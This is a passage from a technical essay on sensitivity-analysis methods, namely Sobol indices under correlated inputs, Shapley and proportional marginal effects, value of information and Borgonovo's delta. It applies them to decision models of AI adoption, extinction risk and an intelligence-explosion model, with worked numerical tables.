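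| Correlation, r | Variance of ln(g/h) | First-order index of each input | Total-order index of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3s² | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 2s² | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | s² | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.2s² | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The model ln g − ln h is a difference with no interactions, but the indices in the last row would indicate a model that consists almost entirely of interactions if the inputs were independent. In the top row, the first-order indices sum to 1.5 and the total-order indices to 0.5, which is impossible for independent inputs.

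### What the Sobol indices still measure

The definitions of both indices still hold when inputs are correlated, but the first-order index of growth then includes what can be inferred about the hazard from growth. At r = 0.9, high growth suggests a high hazard, so an analyst who learns that growth is high learns little about their ratio.

When inputs are correlated, the terms of the decomposition are correlated too, so the indices can't divide the variance into separate parts. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, work through an example with two correlated normal inputs. Applied to ln g − ln h, their formulas give a pair term equal to r times the deviation of ln(g/h) from its mean, even though the model has no interaction. At r = 0.5, the variances of the two single-input terms and the pair term sum to only 75% of the total variance.

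*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that the decomposition is no longer unique when inputs are correlated, and statisticians have proposed other decompositions for this case. Owen and Prieur criticise one common version because it can give an input negative importance, which would rank it below an input that the model does not use. This version also requires a condition that correlated normal inputs do not meet.

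Pick-freeze sampling breaks the link between hazard and growth because it takes the hazard from one row and growth from another. This creates combinations that the analyst may consider impossible. The resulting indices would be for independent inputs, and nothing in the output would show the error.

Results also depend on the spreads and correlations that the analyst assigns to the inputs. Forecasts of the hazard vary more than forecasts of growth, so suppose the standard deviation of ln h is twice that of ln g, with a correlation of 0.5. An increase of 1 in ln g then raises the expected value of ln h by 1 as well, which leaves the expected value of ln(g/h) unchanged. Learning growth therefore removes none of the variance of ln(g/h), and its first-order index is zero. Its total-order index is 0.25, because a quarter of the variance remains when the hazard is known but growth is not.

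The analyst could instead treat growth and the ratio g/h as the two inputs. In this example they are independent, so the usual decomposition works again, and growth has a total-order index of zero. The model and the uncertainty have not changed, but knowing every input except growth now means knowing the ratio rather than the hazard.

Analysts can also treat growth and the hazard as a single group. If the group is independent of γ, Sobol indices for the group and for γ keep their usual meaning. Iooss and Prieur consider grouping unsatisfactory because analysts often need to know about each input separately.

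### Shapley effects

Shapley effects divide the whole variance among individual inputs, whether or not the inputs are correlated. They come from a method Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Art Owen applied it to variance in 2014 for independent inputs. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Song, Nelson and Staum, 2016) named the measure and extended it to dependent inputs.

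If an analyst learns the inputs one at a time, each new input increases the explained variance, Var(E[Y | known inputs]), by an amount that can depend on which inputs the analyst already knows. An input's Shapley effect is its average increase over every possible order, divided by the total variance.

Two inputs can be ordered in only two ways. In the example where the hazard is twice as uncertain as growth, if ln g has a variance of 1, then ln(g/h) has a variance of 3.

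| Order | Added by growth | Added by the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, then hazard | 0 | 3 |
| Hazard, then growth | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Average | 0.375 | 2.625 |
| Shapley effect | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Shapley effects are never negative and always sum to 1. Owen and Prieur explain that Shapley's method is the only way to divide the total that satisfies four conditions. The shares must sum to the total, inputs that always contribute equally must get equal shares, an input that never contributes must get nothing, and the shares from two separate games must add up when the games are combined.

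When the inputs are independent, Shapley effects split each interaction equally among the inputs involved. For T* with γ at 1 or 2, the interaction of 0.28 adds 0.14 to each first-order index, so the Shapley effects are 0.42 for γ and 0.58 for the hazard. For Jones's first set of twelve cutoffs, they are 0.75 for γ, 0.14 for growth and 0.11 for mortality. Growth moves ahead of mortality because it gets half of its large interaction with γ.

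The computation needed for Shapley effects grows quickly with the number of inputs because it involves every subset of them. Five inputs have 31 non-empty subsets, but twenty have more than a million. *Computing Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis* (2021) presents algorithms that reduce the computation for k inputs from the order of k! × k to 2^k, or from about 36 million to 1,024 for ten inputs. Song and colleagues use random sampling to keep the computation manageable.

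Correlated inputs make the analysis more work because the analyst has to draw some inputs from their distribution given the values of the others. Iooss and Prieur used about 730,000 model evaluations for a test function with just three inputs. A surrogate fitted to 200 runs gave satisfactory estimates, while surrogates fitted to 50 or 100 runs were much less accurate.

### Objections to Shapley effects

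A Shapley effect combines an input's own effect, its interactions and its correlations in one number. Hirono and Goda (2026) point out in *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* that the method doesn't separate interaction from dependence. An analyst therefore can't tell from a high value why an input matters.

Shapley effects are shares of the output variance, so they also don't show changes in its total. When ln g and ln h have equal variances, each has a Shapley effect of 0.5 at any correlation below 1. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 cuts the variance of ln(g/h) by 90% but leaves both effects unchanged, so analysts should report the variance as well.

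The most common objection is that an input can get credit for an effect it doesn't have. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, give the example

Y = X₁ + X₂ + 0.001X₃,

where all three inputs have the same variance and X₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. Although X₃ contributes almost nothing to Y, its Shapley effect is 0.20. Even an input that is missing from the model altogether can get a positive share.

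Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, report that this result is called "Shapley's joke". Their alternative replaces equal sharing with proportional sharing. With two inputs, it divides the variance in proportion to the total-order indices, so an input that the model doesn't use gets a share of zero. In Cho and Joseph's example, the share of X₃ falls to 0.0000005. For growth and the hazard in the example with unequal variances, the shares are 0.20 and 0.80, compared with Shapley effects of 0.125 and 0.875. This method also requires calculations for every subset of inputs. Cho and Joseph reduce the number of calculations by first screening out inactive inputs.

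Whether it is a mistake to credit an unused input depends on the purpose of the analysis. Suppose the rate of serious AI accidents has a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the extinction hazard, and the output depends only on that logarithm. If both are normally distributed and the output is linear, the accident rate has a first-order index of 0.64, a total-order index of zero and a Shapley effect of 0.32. The first-order index shows that the accident rate is well worth measuring. The total-order index shows that the model can leave it out, because it adds nothing once the hazard is known. Neither conclusion can be drawn from the Shapley effect alone, which here is the average of the other two indices.

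## Yes-or-no decisions and measures other than variance

A government deciding whether to allow an AI only needs to know whether the extinction risk is below the cutoff, not the cutoff's exact value. The output is then an indicator that equals 1 if adoption is worthwhile and 0 if it isn't. Its Sobol indices can rank the inputs very differently from those of the cutoff.

### Sobol indices for an indicator

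If adoption is worthwhile in a share p of the draws, the indicator Y has a mean of p. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the mean of Y² is also p, and

Var(Y) = p − p² = p(1 − p).

The variance is largest, at 0.25, when the draws split evenly, and it is zero when they all give the same answer. The first-order index is

S_i = Var(P(Y = 1 | X_i)) / [p(1 − p)],

so it measures how far learning an input would move the probability that adoption is worthwhile.

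We can turn Jones's first set of twelve cutoffs into an indicator by choosing an extinction risk and checking which cutoffs exceed it.

| Extinction risk | Cases in which adoption is worthwhile | Index of γ | Index of mortality | Index of growth | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 of 12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 3 of 12 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 70% | 2 of 12 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

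For the cutoff, curvature had a first-order index of 0.68 and mortality had one of 0.10. For the yes-or-no decision at a 10% risk, mortality matters most. Growth has no effect on that decision, because replacing 10% growth with a singularity never moves a cutoff across 10%. At a 70% risk, growth affects the decision but mortality does not.

Thresholds also create interactions between inputs whose effects would otherwise add. Suppose an AI independently scores 0 or 1 on each of two safety tests, with equal chance, and a regulator allows it only if the total is 2. The tests don't interact in their effect on the total. But the first test affects the decision only if the AI scores 1 on the second, and vice versa. If the decision is coded as 1 for allowed and 0 for not allowed, each test alone accounts for a third of its variance, and their interaction accounts for the remaining third.

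*Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) includes a larger example, a system that fails when a weighted sum of its inputs crosses a limit, which happens about 1.4% of the time. Under a standard approximation for such problems, one input accounts for 68% of the total importance, but its first-order index for the failure indicator is only 0.25.

Rare events also take many model runs to analyse. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) notes that pick-freeze estimates for a rare failure often converge too slowly to be practical. It instead uses only the runs that end in failure. If an input's distribution among those runs differs greatly from its overall distribution, learning the input's value would greatly change the probability of failure.

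### A Sobol analysis of AI-driven acceleration

The closest published work to a Sobol analysis of growth-versus-extinction models is *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which has an indicator as its output. It examines whether AI research could set off a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Its model has no extinction term.

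AI can speed up AI research in two ways in this model. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Ideas get harder to find, so each advance takes more research than the last. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold everything back. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. An explosion therefore requires both

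g_ν / g_R > 1 and k × s × g_h / [(1 − σ) × g_R] > 1.

The first ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The second is the same count for the limit that human-only tasks place on research. The table defines the six inputs and gives their first-order indices. Growth rates are in logarithmic units, so a rate of 0.92 means multiplying by about 2.5 each year.

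| Input | Baseline | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency progress, g_ν | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 0.45 |
| Growth of research staff, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 0.11 |
| Scarcity of long research tasks, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 0.02 |
| Ease of substituting one task for another, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Share of g_h due to software, s | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Growth in the length of task AI can complete, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0.00 |

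At the baseline, the two ratios are 1.07 and 3.45, so both conditions hold, though the first only narrowly. Tadepalli then drew the six inputs independently 200,000 times. The efficiency condition held in 56% of draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. If the two conditions were independent, both would hold in 48% of draws. The actual share is slightly higher because slow growth in research staff makes both conditions easier to meet. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since that figure depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

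Learning the values of the other five inputs together would remove 24% of the variance on average, leaving 76%. Efficiency progress therefore has a total-order index of 0.76, of which 0.45 is its own effect and 0.31 comes from interactions with other inputs. The first-order indices of the other five sum to 0.16, so the remaining 0.08 of their 0.24 comes from interactions among those five.

The threshold causes much of this interaction. The logarithm of the efficiency ratio is log g_ν − log g_R, which has no interactions, and efficiency progress accounts for about 85% of its variance. Recording only whether the ratio exceeds 1 gives first-order indices of about 0.63 for efficiency progress and 0.10 for research staff, with an interaction of 0.27. Adding the capability condition lowers the first-order index for efficiency progress to the published 0.45.

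The capability inputs can also matter more than their low indices suggest. In the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, g_ν is above 1.29 and g_R never exceeds 1.15, so the efficiency condition always holds. Whether an explosion occurs in those draws therefore depends entirely on the capability condition, and one occurs in 85% of them. If efficiency progress is that fast, the inputs with indices of 0.02 or less would be among those to study.

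The range for efficiency progress is also questionable. Tadepalli pools four published estimates (1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09) but bases the width of the range on the uncertainty within each estimate, not on the disagreement between them. The lowest estimate therefore falls far outside the range. If it were correct, the efficiency condition would fail for every value of g_R in the table.

### What information is worth to a decision maker

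Information is valuable to a government choosing a policy only if it could change the choice. Tadepalli concludes that better measures of efficiency progress have "the highest value of information" for judging whether an explosion is plausible. This is true for a forecaster who wants the smallest average squared error, but not necessarily for the government.

The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) measures this directly. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines it for a choice among a fixed set of actions as

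EVPPI_i = E[ max over a of E(payoff of a | X_i) ] − max over a of E(payoff of a),

where a is an action. The first term is the average payoff if the decision maker learns X_i and then picks the best action. The second is the payoff of the best action without that knowledge.

A small example shows how far this can differ from a Sobol index. Suppose refusing an AI has a payoff of 0 and adopting it has a payoff of 1 + A + B. A is 8.1 with probability 0.1 and −0.9 otherwise, while B is 2 or −2 with equal probability. Both have a mean of zero. The variance of A is 0.1 × 8.1² + 0.9 × 0.9² = 7.29 and the variance of B is 4, so A accounts for 65% of the variance of the payoff from adopting and B for 35%.

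1. With no research, adopting pays 1 on average, so the government adopts.
2. If it learns A, adopting pays an average of 9.1 or 0.1. Both are above zero, so the government adopts either way, and learning A is worth nothing.
3. If it learns B, adopting pays an average of 3 or −1. The government adopts in the first case and refuses in the second, for an average of 1.5. Learning B is worth 1.5 − 1, or 0.5.

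Input A has the higher Sobol index, but studying it alone has no value. Using an indicator of whether adoption is better than refusal as the output would correct the ranking, with first-order indices of 0.82 for B and 0.09 for A. However, A would still appear to have some value.

A becomes useful once the government knows B. If B is −2, the government would refuse without knowing A, but if it learned that A is 8.1, it would adopt and gain 7.1. This combination occurs 5% of the time, so learning A as well adds 0.355. Knowing both inputs is worth 0.855, more than the sum of their separate values.

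*Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021) shows that an input's EVPPI, divided by the value of knowing all the inputs, equals its first-order index if the decision is to choose a number and the loss is the square of its distance from the true output. Choosing a safety budget may come close to this case, since small errors in either direction cause little loss and large ones cause much more, but choosing between adopting and refusing does not.

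They also analyse the choice between leaving a risky system alone and paying to replace it, which resembles preparing for an intelligence explosion. Suppose an explosion would cost society 100 and preparing would prevent the whole loss. If Tadepalli's shares of draws are treated as probabilities, the expected loss is 49, so a government would prepare if doing so cost 40. An explosion occurs in almost none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress. Learning that progress was this slow would save the 40, so research on efficiency is worth at least a fifth of that, or 8. If preparing cost 90, the government would not prepare. Learning about efficiency progress could not change that decision, because the capability condition holds only 85% of the time and the expected loss therefore could not exceed 85. The research would be worth nothing, although the Sobol index for efficiency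 progress would still be 0.45.

The same thing happens in Jones's richer model. At γ = 2, mortality accounts for 99% of the variance in the four cutoffs. We can find what learning the mortality input is worth by comparing expected welfare with and without AI at different extinction risks, giving the four combinations of growth and mortality equal weight.

| Extinction risk | Best choice without research | Value of learning whether AI halves mortality, as a share of welfare without AI |
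|---|---|---|
| 3% | Adopt | 0 |
| 10% | Adopt | 2.1% |
| 20% | Refuse | 6.9% |
| 35% | Refuse | 0 |

At a 10% risk, for example, adoption gives an average welfare of 311 per person if mortality stays the same, compared with 325 without AI. Learning this before deciding saves about 14 units in half the cases, for an average gain of 2.1% of 325. Learning the growth rate alone is worth about 0.3% at a 20% risk and nothing at the other three risk levels. Research on mortality is most valuable when the extinction risk is close to 20%, because the government is then nearly indifferent between adopting and refusing.

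Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, found similar gaps in real assessments. One assessment concerned a basin to hold floodwater from the Danube, which would cost €41.8 million and have an expected benefit of €48.5 million at a discount rate of 2%. Uncertainty about indirect flood damage had a first-order index of 0.34, and resolving it was worth €215,000. At a discount rate of 1%, the index stayed the same, but the basin was so clearly worthwhile that resolving the uncertainty was worth almost nothing. In a comparison of three Swiss sites for nuclear waste, the rate at which the rock is rising strongly affected the estimated risk at every site, but learning that rate was worth nothing because the same site was safest at every rate.

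EVPPI is calculated as if research revealed an input exactly, so it is an upper bound on the value of any real study of that input. It can also cover only what research could reveal. A study might establish that an AI carries a 10% extinction risk, but no study can show in advance whether the extinction will happen. Straub and colleagues therefore separate uncertainty that research could reduce from uncertainty due to chance. In one of their examples, learning everything knowable was worth €0.92 million, and also foreseeing random events would have raised that to €2.3 million.

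EVPPI for the curvature γ has a problem with units, because it requires comparing welfare across utility curves whose scales are set by convention. An analyst can avoid this by reporting the probability that learning γ would change the decision, but that probability doesn't measure how much the change would gain. In the same example by Straub and colleagues, two inputs had nearly equal chances of changing the decision, 37% and 36%, but learning them was worth €336,000 and €459,000 respectively.

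### Borgonovo's delta

Variance can also be a poor summary when there is no immediate decision. An input might change the shape of the output's distribution without much affecting its mean. Emanuele Borgonovo's delta, published in 2007, compares the whole distribution of the output before and after an analyst learns an input:

δ_i = ½ × E[ ∫ |f_Y(y) − f_Y|Xi(y)| dy ].

Here f_Y is the probability density of the output and f_Y|Xi is its density once X_i is known. The integral is the area between the two curves. Delta is 0 if learning the input never changes the distribution, and it can't exceed 1.

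For an output with only a few possible values, the same calculation works with probabilities. In the four-case example of T*, the best number of years to run the AI is 40 with probability 1/4, 4.5 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 1/2. Learning that the hazard is 1% changes these probabilities to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The absolute changes sum to 1, and half of that is 0.5. Learning that the hazard is 2% also gives 0.5, so the hazard's delta is 0.5. The same steps give 0.25 for γ.

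These values would be the same if the output were consumption at the stopping point instead of years, because delta doesn't change under any strictly increasing transformation of the output, as *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) notes. The Sobol indices do change. They are 0.44 for the hazard and 0.28 for γ when the output is years, but almost equal when it is consumption.

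The drawback of this stability is that delta doesn't reflect how far an input moves the output. If a planner with γ = 2 ran the AI for 39 years instead of 4.5, curvature would hardly matter, but curvature's delta would still be 0.25. Delta also has no equivalent of Sobol's division of the variance into separate effects and interactions. According to *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021), this makes the deltas of groups of inputs hard to interpret.

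One study has applied delta to a model of AI risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each attempts in a year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. Human experts estimated how AI would change these factors for one kind of attack, and language models acting as experts did so for all nine. The researchers combined the estimates by simulation at three levels of AI capability. No single factor was enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and they concluded that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty.

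Delta can also separate the causes of a disaster from the causes of its severity. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures* (Derennes, Morio and Simatos, 2019) uses a model in which the loss is X₁, plus the absolute value of X₂ if X₁ is above 3. A loss above 3 counts as a failure. On a version of delta that measures influence on whether failure occurs, X₁ scores 0.999 and X₂ scores 0. When delta is calculated only among failures, X₁ scores 0.08 and X₂ scores 0.77. A regulator would therefore study X₁ to prevent failures and X₂ to limit their damage.

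### Indices for a quantile or another goal

Some policies depend on a particular part of the distribution. A cautious government might want a safety budget large enough in 95% of cases, which is the 95th percentile of the budget needed. Fort and colleagues define indices for goals like this by replacing the squared error with a penalty whose average is smallest at the quantity of interest. The index is the expected fraction by which learning the input's value reduces the smallest average penalty.

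Under squared error, the best estimate is the mean, and the index is the ordinary first-order index. For the 95th percentile, the penalty per unit is 19 times as large for underestimation as for overestimation. The resulting index is therefore also a kind of value of information for someone who would much rather spend too much than too little.

In one of their examples, Y = X₁ + X₂, where X₁ is positive with a long upper tail and X₂ has the same distribution with its sign reversed. Each input has a Sobol index of 0.5. Their formulas give the following indices for three quantiles.

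| Quantile | Index of X₁ | Index of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 95th percentile | 0.70 | 0.09 |

Very high outputs come mostly from X₁ and very low ones from X₂, which the Sobol indices can't show. Fort and colleagues also examine the test function in which X₃ has a first-order index of zero and X₂ has one of 0.44. At extreme quantiles, X₃ matters more than X₂.

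### Matching the measure to the policy question

An analyst can often calculate several of these measures from the same model runs. To estimate EVPPI, for example, Straub and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each option's payoff against one input, then pick the option with the highest curve at each value of that input. The choice of measure therefore depends mainly on the question the analyst wants to answer.

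| Question about an AI policy | Measure |
|---|---|
| Which input would most improve an estimate of the acceptable extinction risk? | First-order Sobol index of the risk cutoff |
| Which inputs can the model safely hold fixed? | Total-order Sobol index |
| Which input would most improve a forecast of whether adoption is worthwhile? | First-order Sobol index of the indicator |
| Which study should a government pay for before it decides? | EVPPI, compared with the cost of the study |
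| How likely is a finding to change the decision? | Probability of a decision change |
| What determines the budget that would be enough in 95% of cases? | Index for the 95th percentile |
| Which input most changes the whole distribution of outcomes, whatever the scale? | Borgonovo's delta |
| If a disaster happens, what determines how bad it is? | Borgonovo's delta among the runs that end in disaster |
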